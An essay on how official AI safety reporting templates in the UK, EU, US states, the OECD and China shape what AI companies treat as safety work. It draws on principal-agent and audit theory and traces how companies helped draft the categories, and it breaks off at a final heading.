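# How government reporting templates shape what AI companies treat as safety

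## What official templates ask AI companies to report

Since 2023, governments and international bodies have issued questionnaires, codes and disclosure laws for developers of advanced AI. Each comes with a reporting template, an official set of headings, questions or required items under which a company describes its safety work. "Safety" has no agreed definition, so whoever writes the headings partly decides what the word covers. It is unclear whether the headings also affect the work itself, leading companies to do more on the topics listed and less on others.

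### The UK request of 2023

The United Kingdom produced one of the first templates. In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The replies went online on 27 October. A press release, the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, named six companies: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The page that collects the policies, the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), lists a seventh, Inflection, and gives the nine areas that the companies had to address:

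1. Responsible capability scaling, a framework for managing risk as a company builds more capable models.
2. Model evaluations and red teaming, meaning tests of a model, including deliberate attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of it.
3. Model reporting and information sharing, with governments and with users.
4. Security controls including securing model weights, the numerical parameters that training produces and that a thief could copy.
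5. Reporting structure for vulnerabilities, a channel through which outsiders can report flaws.
6. Identifiers of AI-generated material, such as watermarks.
7. Prioritising research on risks posed by AI.
8. Preventing and monitoring model misuse.
9. Data input controls and audits, to find and remove training data likely to give a model dangerous capabilities.

On the same day, the government published a companion paper with the same main title, which broke each area into practices. Responsible capability scaling has seven, including setting risk thresholds in advance and preparing to pause development if a model reaches one without the agreed safeguards. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a group of academics and AI researchers, counted 42 practices across the nine areas.

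The government called the paper "a potential menu" and said that it was not mandating any combination of policies. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues nonetheless treated the list's 42 items as best practice and scored each company out of 84, two points per item. The scoring did not change the list's legal force, but it gave any company that cared about its score a reason to write something under every heading.

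Six of the nine headings the companies received correspond to voluntary commitments that many leading developers had already made at the White House in July 2023. The companion paper also drew partly on practices that some of these developers already followed.

### Practices and risks

The UK's nine headings are practice categories, which name things a company does, such as red teaming or auditing training data. A company can do either with almost any harm in mind. A risk category names the harm itself, such as help with biological weapons or harmful manipulation.

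A template that lists practices lets companies choose which harms to test for. One developer could test its model for help with nerve agents and another for advice that would worsen an eating disorder, and both could truthfully fill in the box for model evaluations and red teaming. A template that lists risks specifies the harm but gives the company more room to decide how to test for it. If templates do influence where companies direct their efforts, a list of practices would probably lead them to favour particular methods, and a list of risks would lead them to focus on particular harms.

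The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a questionnaire for the G7 that, like the UK request, asks almost entirely about practices. According to *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), its areas include transparency, governance, content authentication and safety research.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models starts with harms. Providers of the most advanced models must always assess four specified risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's appendix directs them to consider risks to public health, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society, according to *GPAI COP Policy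 Analysis* (2025) by the Dutch organisation ALLAI. The code also has headings for company practices. One commitment, the subject of DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk and what staff, money and computing power they get.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, combines the two in a less obvious way. The law requires large frontier AI developers to publish a framework covering ten items, all of them practices, such as setting thresholds, using outside assessors, securing unreleased weights and responding to incidents. But most of the items refer to "catastrophic risk", which the law defines so that it covers only three kinds of model behaviour and only harm above a high threshold of deaths, injuries or property damage. A developer could therefore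 complete all ten items without mentioning any harm outside that definition.

China's national standard on the security of generative AI services has the longest list of harms, with 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable output in specialised services. A company selling the same model in China, the EU and California would face three rather different official descriptions of its risks.

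### The main templates and their legal force

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Template | Date | Does it bind? | Who reads the answers | What the headings name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | No | The public; no set form of report | Practices, including red teaming, security of weights and marking of AI content |
| UK request | Made September 2023; replies published October 2023 | No | UK government and the public | Nine practice areas |
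| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | No | The public, with more detail for governments | Practices for managing severe risks; each company chooses the risks |
| Hiroshima framework | February 2025; version 2.0 in May 2026 | No | Anyone; the OECD publishes the reports | Practices |
| EU general-purpose AI code | July 2025 | The code is voluntary; the AI Act duties behind it bind | The EU's AI Office | Four named risks, wider types of risk, and practices |
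| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | The public for frameworks; a state office for confidential reports | Ten practices, most of them tied to three kinds of catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Final version signed March 2026 | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | The public for frameworks; a state office for confidential reports | The same ten practices and three kinds of risk |
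| Chinese generative AI standard | In effect since November 2025 | Formally a recommended standard; regulators use it when they register services | Chinese internet regulators | 31 risks in five groups |

The oldest rows of the table have changed least, and neither the White House list nor the UK list has become law. At the Seoul summit, which followed Bletchley, companies committed to publishing what became known as frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on which severe risks a developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set threshold. Those commitments were also voluntary, but California and New York have since made a version of them compulsory for large developers.

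The Hiroshima framework, named after the G7 process that Japan began in 2023, remains voluntary but has expanded. It follows the 11 actions in the G7's code of conduct, and its first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, many small firms, a Paris transport operator and a preparatory school. The new version has separate questions for organisations that develop models, those that build applications and those that only deploy them. Comparisons between the first round and the next will have to allow for changes in both the questions and the respondents.

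The EU code's chairs call it a "voluntary tool" for complying with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A developer may decline to follow the code, but it must then satisfy the same regulator in some other way, because the Act's duties are compulsory. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, writes the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

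SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin law firm, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law lets developers design their own risk management but requires them to disclose it, and public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes this approach as a way to gather evidence for later policy. California may soon go further. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that it set baseline standards itself and require independent testing, though these are not yet law (summarised in Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

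The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of California's text, including the ten items and the definition of catastrophic risk. It differs mainly in how reporting works. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Registration for large developers has already opened, and the state's attorney general has set up an enforcement unit, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Illinois has passed a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two.

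It is uncertain how long the state laws will last. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome, according to the law blog Alston Privacy. California's laws are now among the targets of a Justice Department task force, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

### Three claims that need different evidence

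People who say that templates "shape" AI safety may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that a template changes what companies write, and a researcher needs dated documents to support it. The claim gains support if company policies first mention a topic soon after an official list names it, and more support if companies outside the list's reach did not make the same change. Sometimes the effect is visible in the text itself. Anthropic's answer to the British request, *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*, follows the government's headings almost word for word.

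A second claim is that a template increases work on the matters it lists. Testing this requires data on staff hours, budgets, computing power, tests run and safeguards installed. A rise in these after the template appeared would not be enough to support the claim, because safety teams at the large developers might have grown anyway. Researchers would need to compare what a company did with what it would have done without the template. They usually approximate this with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change at companies the rule covered with the change at similar companies it did not. A comparison group is hard to find here because there are so few frontier developers and most are subject to the same templates.

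The strongest claim is that a template reduces work on matters it leaves out (crowding out). A template may also help such work (spillover), for example if a team hired to test for one listed harm builds tools that help with an unlisted one. To tell which has happened, someone has to measure the unlisted work, but the template collects no information about it.

The share of safety staff working on unlisted risks can also fall without their number falling. If a company with 20 people on listed risks and 20 on unlisted ones hires ten more for the listed risks, the unlisted share drops from 50% to 40%, but the same 20 people are still doing the same work. If the company instead moves ten people from unlisted to listed risks, the unlisted share drops to 25% and only ten people still work on unlisted risks. The second case is clearly crowding out, and the first would be too if, without the template,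 some of the new hires would have worked on unlisted risks.

### Why published documents settle only the first

A published policy is direct evidence of what a company writes, but for the other two claims it is the company's description of itself. A company that reports red teaming for biological risks may have started because a government asked, or it may have been doing the work for years and now has a place to report it. It may also have done little beyond drafting the paragraph. This would be symbolic compliance, which means producing the documents and offices that a rule calls for without changing the underlying work. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues scored how clearly the companies' policies matched the government's practices, and a high score is compatible with all three possibilities.

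Omissions are also hard to interpret. If a company's answer doesn't mention emotional dependence on chatbots, the company may have no one working on it, or it may have a large team whose work doesn't fit any of the form's headings. Companies helped supply the categories too, so when the headings closely match a company's work, that may be because the headings were based on it.

Much of the relevant material is not public. In California, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries and incident reports are exempt from public records requests. New York has the same arrangement. Both states also let companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security.

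The newer laws make documents somewhat better evidence of the listed work than the voluntary letters of 2023 were. Large developers in California and New York must follow the frameworks they publish and may not make materially false statements about how they carry them out. In New York, a violation can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. But companies write their own frameworks, so they can reduce their risk of penalties by promising less. Neither law requires a developer to report how much it spent on the listed risks before, or what it has stopped doing since.

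## Theories of how a reporting list changes what an organisation works on

Economists and sociologists studied official measures long before governments applied any to AI companies. The economic theory concerns how an organisation divides its effort between work that outsiders can see and work they can't. Sociologists have looked more at how measurement changes people's idea of their job, and at whether it changes anything besides the paperwork. The theories predict different effects of a reporting template on safety work, and each could be tested against evidence.

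### Effort on measured and unmeasured tasks

The standard economic account is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). A principal, such as an employer, wants an agent to do several tasks. The agent finds effort burdensome and decides how much to put into each task. The principal can't see the effort, only imperfect measures of its results, and some tasks have no measure at all.

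The leading example in Holmström and Milgrom's "Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (1991) is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills on the exam. A model with a single task cannot represent this concern, because a bonus can only make the teacher work harder. In a model with several tasks, the bonus also affects how teachers divide their attention.

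Whether untested skills suffer depends on how teaching basic skills affects the effort needed to teach other skills. If time spent on basic skills makes it harder to find time for anything else, the tasks are substitutes, and a bonus for one reduces effort on the other. If preparing a lesson on basic skills makes a lesson on reasoning easier to prepare, the tasks are complements, and a bonus for one increases effort on both. The teacher's choice does not depend on whether the two kinds of skill are more valuable to pupils in combination.

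In the case of reporting templates, the government is the principal and the AI company is the agent. Governments don't pay companies a bonus for safety work, so the reward has to be something else, such as avoiding a fine, getting a good score from outside researchers or having an easier relationship with a regulator.

### A worked example

Suppose a company puts effort a into listed risks and effort b into unlisted ones. It receives a reward r for each unit of a and s for each unit of b. The reward for unlisted work could include fewer lawsuits, better press and the satisfaction of staff who care about the problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people do some work without a bonus.

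The company's cost is (a² + b²)/2 + g·a·b. Because of the squared terms, each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. The number g, which lies between -1 and 1, determines how listed and unlisted work affect each other's cost. Doing more listed work raises the cost of unlisted work when g is positive and lowers it when g is negative.

The company increases each kind of effort until the last unit costs as much as it brings in. This gives two equations, r = a + g·b and s = b + g·a, with the solution:

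a = (r - g·s)/(1 - g²)

b = (s - g·r)/(1 - g²)

Suppose a new template raises the reward for listed work from 1 to 1.5 and leaves the reward for unlisted work at 1.

| g | Listed effort (a) | Unlisted effort (b) | Unlisted share of all effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 → 1.33 | 0.67 → 0.33 | 50% → 20% |
| 0 | 1 → 1.5 | 1 → 1 | 50% → 40% |
| -0.5 | 2 → 2.67 | 2 → 2.33 | 50% → 47% |

Listed effort rises in every row, but unlisted effort halves in the first, stays the same in the second and rises in the third. The sign of g therefore determines whether the list crowds out unlisted work or spills over into it. The unlisted share falls in all three rows, even in the third, where unlisted effort rises.

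With g at 0.5, total effort also rises, from 1.33 to 1.67. A company could truthfully report that it was doing more safety work than before, even though its work on unlisted risks had halved. If the reward for listed work reached 2, unlisted work would stop.

The example holds s fixed, but a template might also change s. Journalists and investors could start to treat a completed official form as proof that a company is safe, and pay less attention to everything else. If s fell from 1 to 0.8 with g at zero, unlisted effort would fall from 1 to 0.8, even though listed and unlisted work weren't competing. A heading for "other risks" could have the opposite effect by giving companies some credit for work on harms that the template doesn't name.

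### When crowding out is worth it

Some crowding out may be acceptable if the listed risks matter much more than the unlisted ones. Suppose a unit of listed work is worth L to society and a unit of unlisted work is worth U. Let s be the company's reward for a unit of unlisted work, and let g be the amount of unlisted work displaced by each extra unit of listed work. If the company's costs count as costs to society, the best reward for a unit of listed work is L - g·(U - s). This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula without the measurement error and with a reward for unlisted work added.

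Suppose L = 1.5, U = 2 and s = 1, so that the company gets only half the social value of its unlisted work. If g is 0.5, the best reward for listed work is 1, and raising it to 1.5 would do harm overall. If g is -0.5, the best reward is 2, so 1.5 would be too low. A government that doesn't know the sign of g can't tell whether a reward of 1.5 is too high or too low.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's more extreme case, a homeowner wants a builder to finish on time, which is easy to measure, and to take care over details, which isn't. If the job is worthless without that care, and the two goals compete for the same hours, the best contract includes no bonus for finishing on time. The example shows that being able to measure something well isn't enough reason to reward it, though few people would argue that governments should therefore ask AI companies nothing about biological weapons.

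### What would make g positive or negative

Shared resources increase g. A safety researcher who spends the week preparing tests for biological risks can't spend it interviewing people who have become dependent on a chatbot. Computing power can be just as scarce, especially in the weeks before a release, when every team wants to test the same model. Management time may be the hardest to expand, because a company can hire more testers, but the few executives who decide whether to delay a launch can read only a limited number of reports.

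Shared tools lower g. Software that runs thousands of test conversations about nerve agents can also run them about self-harm, and methods that bring out abilities a model doesn't normally show may work for many kinds of harm. Safety culture could also matter if engineers who get used to reporting one kind of problem begin to report others.

A company probably has no single value of g. Tests for help with cyberattacks and tests for help with biological weapons have a lot in common, since both measure what a model can do for a skilled attacker. Emotional dependence develops over months of ordinary use, and studying it takes different data and specialists. The value may also change over time. Staff numbers are roughly fixed in the month after a new rule arrives, but two years later the company may have hired more people and built tools that everyone can use.

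The effect of a reporting list also depends on how a company divides its work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, under their assumptions, an employer should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and those that are hardest to measure to another. The employer can then reward the measurable work strongly without drawing anyone away from the rest. An AI company could do something similar by giving a team for unlisted risks its own staff and computing budget. This would help only if the executives who set budgets didn't move those resources to the listed risks. The result also requires that the employer can separate tasks freely, which Holmstrom and Milgrom warn is often impossible.

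Most of the 1991 article assumes that tasks compete for attention. The authors acknowledge that this assumption leaves out tasks that make each other easier, so the article is poor support for a general claim that measuring one thing always harms another.

The model is also easy to misuse because it is so flexible. A researcher can explain a fall in unlisted work after the fact by saying that g was positive, or a rise by saying it was negative. To test the theory, a researcher has to predict the likely sign of g beforehand, by finding out which teams share staff, computers and managers. Unlisted work should then fall most where teams share the most. If it fell just as much at companies whose unlisted-risk teams had protected budgets, competition for resources would be the wrong explanation. Researchers have run tests of this kind in nursing homes, because regulators publish measures of only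 some aspects of the care there.

### How people change when they are measured

In the economic model, introducing the measure does not change the agent's aims. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder doubted that this was realistic. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), they used interviews with staff at American law schools to study the effect of the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings. They called the effect "reactivity", meaning that people change their behaviour because someone is evaluating or measuring them.

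Espeland and Sauder described two ways that rankings change schools. One is a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a small and perhaps meaningless difference in rank leads stronger applicants to choose the higher-ranked school, and a year later the schools really do differ. The other is commensuration, which means expressing different qualities on a single scale. Once a school's teaching, reputation and library are combined into one number, anyone can compare that school with every other, and qualities left out of the number become easier to ignore.

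Law schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high test scores and into brochures aimed at the academics who rated their reputation. Careers staff spent time tracking down graduates to find out whether they had jobs, because employment rates counted towards the ranking. Some schools placed weaker applicants in part-time programmes, where their test scores did not then count towards the ranking. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a cruder form of gaming, in which a South Carolina teacher gave pupils answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating.

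AI reporting templates are a weaker kind of measurement than rankings. The OECD publishes companies' answers without ranking them, and descriptive answers have no inherent rank. But outsiders can add a ranking, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues did when they scored companies' replies to the UK. If Espeland and Sauder's account applies to AI, scored templates should change companies' priorities more than unscored ones, and the changes should show up in what staff regard as "real" safety work.

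The two theories also predict different outcomes when a template disappears. In the multitask model, a company whose incentives return to what they were goes back to its old division of effort. Under reactivity, some of the change should last, because the company has hired people who think in the template's categories and promoted managers who did well by them. If a court struck down one of the American state laws while other pressures on companies stayed about the same, and companies immediately returned to their earlier priorities, that would be strong evidence that the template had not changed how people thought.

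### Auditing what can be audited

Regulators mostly learn about safety work through documents, which they may send someone to check. Michael Power, a lecturer in accounting at the London School of Economics, examined this kind of checking in *The Audit Explosion* (1994) and *The Audit Society* (1997), while auditing was spreading from company accounts to British hospitals, schools and universities.

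Power argued that auditors often can't judge the quality of the work they audit. An auditor who isn't a physicist can't easily tell whether a physics lecture was good, but can find out whether the university has a procedure for reviewing lectures and whether someone signed the forms. Audit therefore becomes a check on an organisation's own system of control. Organisations respond by building systems that leave a clear trail of records, and staff who keep those records gradually come to see their work in terms of what gets recorded.

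Auditing can go wrong in two ways. The records the auditor inspects may have little to do with the work, which carries on as before (Power called this decoupling). Or the audit may come to dominate the work, and staff drop useful tasks because they can't document them (colonisation). Only colonisation would be crowding out. With decoupling, the main loss is the time people spend on the records.

An auditor could easily confirm that an AI company set a threshold, ran a test on a certain date and had a named executive approve the result. Confirming that the test would have detected a dangerous ability would be much harder. An open-ended search for failures nobody has thought of is harder still to audit, because a month without findings looks much the same whether the researchers were thorough or lazy.

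Power's account suggests that templates might distort work on listed risks as well as draw effort away from unlisted ones. A company could do more standard tests for biological misuse and less of the exploratory work that might reveal a new route to it. Researchers could test this by tracking both kinds of work before and after outside audits begin. It would count against Power's account if exploratory work grew as fast as routine testing.

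### Symbolic compliance and the regulator's idea of compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, which discusses her 1992 article, explains that the law banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so organisations had to work out what compliance meant. Many created equal opportunity offices, anti-harassment policies and grievance procedures. These were visible signs of good faith, but an employer could have all of them and still hire and promote much as it had before.

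Edelman (2016) set out the full theory in the book *Working Law*. Personnel managers and lawyers recommend certain offices and procedures, and other employers copy them until they look like ordinary good practice. Employers then point to them in court, and judges begin to treat them as evidence that an employer doesn't discriminate. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the organisations that the law regulates have helped to decide what it requires. According to *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of the book, the resulting practices appear to prohibit discrimination but do little to change it.

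*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues) analysed 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges became more likely over time to defer to employers' compliance structures. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on the existence of these structures without examining whether they worked. The second finding is a correlation, so the judges' reliance may not have caused the wins. Judges may have relied on the structures most readily in cases the employer was going to win anyway, or may have cited them to justify a decision they had already reached.

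The multitask model can account for symbolic compliance if writing is added as a third activity. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for measures that an agent can improve without doing the work the principal wants, such as accounting figures that a manager can manipulate. If the reward depends on how a safety framework reads, and writing well takes less effort than testing well, a higher reward will mostly lead the company to do more writing.

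AI law has some of the features Edelman described. California, for example, holds developers to frameworks they write themselves. If one company's framework becomes the model for the rest, officials may come to regard anything that looks like it as adequate.

AI regulation also differs from discrimination law in that the EU's AI Office can test a model itself, whereas a judge in a discrimination case usually has to reconstruct a decision that an employer made years earlier. Edelman's theory implies that the office will usually review only companies' documents anyway. If the office regularly penalised companies with complete and well-written frameworks because their safeguards failed in testing, the theory would be a poor guide to AI regulation.

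### The case for lists

When his pamphlet came out, Power wrote in The Independent that "often very demanding" audits were necessary because, without strict oversight, both business and the public sector tended towards fraud and waste. But he complained that Britain had taken a narrow form of audit too far and let it displace other kinds of accountability. Supporters of templates can accept much of this and still argue that AI companies are nowhere near being audited to that extent.

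Crowding out is mainly a danger at companies that already do a good deal of voluntary work, because a developer with no safety programme has no unlisted work to lose. In the worked example, a company with no reward for unlisted work (s = 0) and g = 0.5 does no unlisted work. Raising its reward for listed work from zero to 1.5 therefore adds 1.5 units of listed effort and displaces nothing. A government might reasonably accept some loss at the most careful developers in return for a minimum standard at the careless ones, particularly if a single careless developer could cause a disaster.

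Lists can also help safety staff get more resources. A head of safety who asks for ten more researchers has a stronger case if the law requires the company to describe their work. The new money may come from the marketing budget or from shareholders, in which case listed and unlisted safety work needn't compete for funding. Even the offices that Edelman regarded as symbolic could have this effect, since she recognised that they could create a group of employees with a reason to press for the law's aims.

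Common headings also make it easier to compare companies. A regulator that sees only one developer's poor test result can't tell whether the developer made little effort or the test is hard for everyone. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that comparing agents can give the principal a more sensitive measure of performance. But Espeland and Sauder blamed comparison for much of the distortion at law schools, so a template that makes companies easier to judge may also make their behaviour worse. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the answers reflect something real about each company or just how well it writes.

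The economic theory gives some support even to incomplete lists. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite an argument by the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz for subsidising home fire extinguishers. People with fire insurance take too few precautions against fire, and a government can't reward every sensible precaution, but it can make extinguishers cheaper. AI companies may likewise do too little about many harms that fall on other people. If so, rewarding the work that a government can see is better than rewarding none, provided that it doesn't displace too much of the work a government can't see.

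The case for lists would fail if safety budgets didn't grow after a government introduced a template, or if the weakest companies reported more safety work without doing more. The results would be harder to interpret if weak companies did more work on listed risks while strong ones did less on unlisted risks. Whether the public was safer would then depend on how dangerous the unlisted risks were, and a government that leaves a risk off its list may know little about it.

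## Drafting records: how far the companies supplied the categories

Much of what governments know about the risks of advanced AI comes from the companies that build it, and several of those companies helped write the templates. If a company's safety policy looks like an official list, the company may have followed the list, or officials may have copied the company. Drafting records can sometimes show which came first. One of the most complete records covers "responsible capability scaling", the first heading in the UK's 2023 request.

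### From a company policy to an official heading

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was called ARC Evals in 2023. According to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), it came up with the idea for an early form of the frontier safety framework, which included a promise to pause if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy on 19 September and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration".

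Politicians were already interested. That month the Californian state senator Scott Wiener proposed a bill, SB 294, that would have required AI labs to "practice responsible scaling", according to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. METR wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, dated 26 September 2023, that it had been consulting "several parties" on the idea. A footnote to those words lists a Californian senator's press release, a speech and tweets by Michelle Donelan, and a blog post by Anthropic. If METR advised all three, Anthropic's policy and the British heading could resemble each other without either being modelled on the other.

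Donelan's request to the companies also dates from September, but the UK Government press release gives only the month, so the request may have come before or after Anthropic published its policy. Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of ARC Evals' work and of "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, the EU and the US. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British government, Anthropic welcomed the government's support for the idea, said it would like every frontier developer to adopt such a policy, and continued, "This motivated the publication of our Responsible Scaling Policy". "This" could mean the government's support or Anthropic's own wish to set an example.

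The British paper followed on 27 October and drew partly on processes some companies already used. The UK Government wrote that it had "collaborated and engaged with" companies, academics and civil society throughout the drafting. Most of the paper's recommendations on responsible capability scaling closely match METR's earlier outline.

| METR's components, September 2023 | UK Government's practices, October 2023 |
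|---|---|
| Limits: abilities that would make further scaling unsafe | Setting risk thresholds in advance |
| Protections needed to contain the risks | Committing to extra safeguards at each threshold |
| Evaluation: catching early warning signs | Assessing risks before development and release, then monitoring |
| Response: readiness to pause | Preparing to pause if safeguards are not in place |
| Accountability, including outside checks | Internal accountability and outside verification |
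| No separate component | Adapting safeguards to each stage of deployment |
| No separate component | Sharing details with governments and other AI companies |

Officials also widened the range of harms. Anthropic had limited its policy to disasters on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The British paper gave fraud as an example of a risk that a threshold might cover.

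The think tank IAPS then used the British guidance to evaluate Anthropic's policy, which IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* calls "the original example". A good result on such a test partly reflects how much the government had borrowed from people who worked on policies like Anthropic's.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already preparing

On 26 October, the day before the British paper came out, OpenAI (2023) wrote that it was developing a Preparedness Framework to track risks including cyberattacks, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and models acting autonomously. OpenAI avoided the term "responsible scaling policy" because a model's abilities can rise sharply without a significant increase in scale. The name "Preparedness Framework" may have been recent, since Microsoft (2023) referred in its reply to OpenAI's "in-progress Responsible Development Policy".

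OpenAI published the framework that December (OpenAI, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, 2025). In the first version, OpenAI described the framework as one way of meeting the White House commitments of July 2023 and acknowledged other organisations' responsible scaling policies.

Google DeepMind (2023) told the British government that many of the questions in the government's letter concerned processes "already embedded across our entire organisation". Others concerned practices the company was still building or exploring, including a scheme to place each model in a risk category before training and apply safeguards to match. The company released its framework on 17 May 2024, the week before the Seoul summit, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. In the announcement, the company called its approach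 "responsible capability scaling", the British government's phrase.

The heading may have hastened both frameworks, or it may only have given the companies a place to mention them. A company that says it is "preparing" a policy may have a nearly finished draft or only a plan made after the letter arrived. OpenAI published within about two months of its reply, so it had probably done much of the work already. Google DeepMind took almost seven months, which left more time for outside influence, but the approaching summit may have mattered more than the heading. Internal drafts from before September 2023 would help settle the question.

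The order of events also differs between headings. OpenAI had published two system cards, which describe a model's behaviour and risks, before the White House commitments, so the British heading on model reporting did not start that practice. After the commitments, OpenAI began testing a tool to recognise images made by its DALL·E 3 model and helped set up an industry working group on disclosing dangerous capabilities. Government influence is more plausible for these projects, although OpenAI wrote only that they came after the commitments, not that the commitments caused them.

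The UK Government presented two of its nine headings, on misuse and on training data, as its own additions to what companies had promised in July. Even these had precedents, since Anthropic was already using software to detect harmful prompts and OpenAI was filtering hate speech, adult content and spam out of its training data. The government went further on training data by asking companies to look for material that could give a model dangerous capabilities.

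The list seems to have changed during the exercise. Google DeepMind described the request as covering seven areas, while Anthropic, which first sent its answers in a letter of 5 October, counted nine. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both answered under the title "priority research and investment on societal, safety and security risks", but the government published the heading as "prioritising research on risks posed by AI". The two companies probably took their shared wording from the original request letter. If so, someone removed "societal" from the heading before publication, though the accompanying text still mentioned social impacts.

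### Who helped to write the Hiroshima questionnaire

Companies had a more formal role in the Hiroshima framework. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, list 17 organisations that contributed to it:

- **Companies:** Anthropic, AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, iGenius, Leonardo, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, NEC, NTT, OpenAI and OpenText.
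- **Other organisations:** DFKI, a German research centre; LNE, a French testing laboratory; and SaferAI, a non-profit.

The questionnaire was based on a code of conduct that the G7 had already agreed. The OECD tested a draft with 20 organisations from ten countries between July and September 2024, according to the UK Government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). After the pilot, it planned to compare the draft with existing reporting frameworks and remove duplication. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* that the designers wanted to spare global organisations from doing the same work twice. A questionnaire designed in this way will tend to match documents that large companies already have.

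Helping to draft the questions did not commit anyone to answering them. The OECD's list of reports up to 19 November 2026 includes eight of the 17 contributors, counting Amazon's report for AWS, or nine if Google's report also covers Google DeepMind. Meta, Mistral AI, Databricks, iGenius and Leonardo had not filed. A public pledge was a better predictor of who would report. When the OECD (2025) launched the framework, it named 13 companies that had promised to report, and all of them did so by the end of October 2025.

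Most organisations that now file were not among the 17. They filed 28 of the 35 reports published in 2026, although some may have joined the pilot. Researchers who want to know whether the questionnaire changes behaviour would learn more from studying these newcomers than from studying Microsoft or OpenAI, which helped to write it. They would still have to consider that the newcomers volunteered, perhaps because they already had good answers.

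Companies can also use their answers to influence later rules. Some of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed saw their reports as a way to contribute to regulation. If a government reads the reports before writing a law, the law may resemble company practice and be easy for companies to comply with.

### When a law copies voluntary practice

California's SB 53 builds on what companies were already doing. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored the bill, pointed to the safety evaluations and cybersecurity protections that several Californian developers had designed, and said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". Experts also influenced the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts to recommend workable rules.

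SB 53 may stop a developer from abandoning a safety framework it had before the law, when a competitor is later about to release a stronger model and the safeguards look burdensome. Comparing the company before and after the law would not reveal this effect, because the company would appear unchanged.

Successive drafts of SB 53 and the EU code could show more about companies' influence. If companies objected to a risk, whether it stayed on the list would help show how much power they had over the categories. Researchers would need the companies' comments as well as the drafts, because officials might also remove a risk when nobody knows how to test for it, or when other groups ask them to.

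### Capture or expertise

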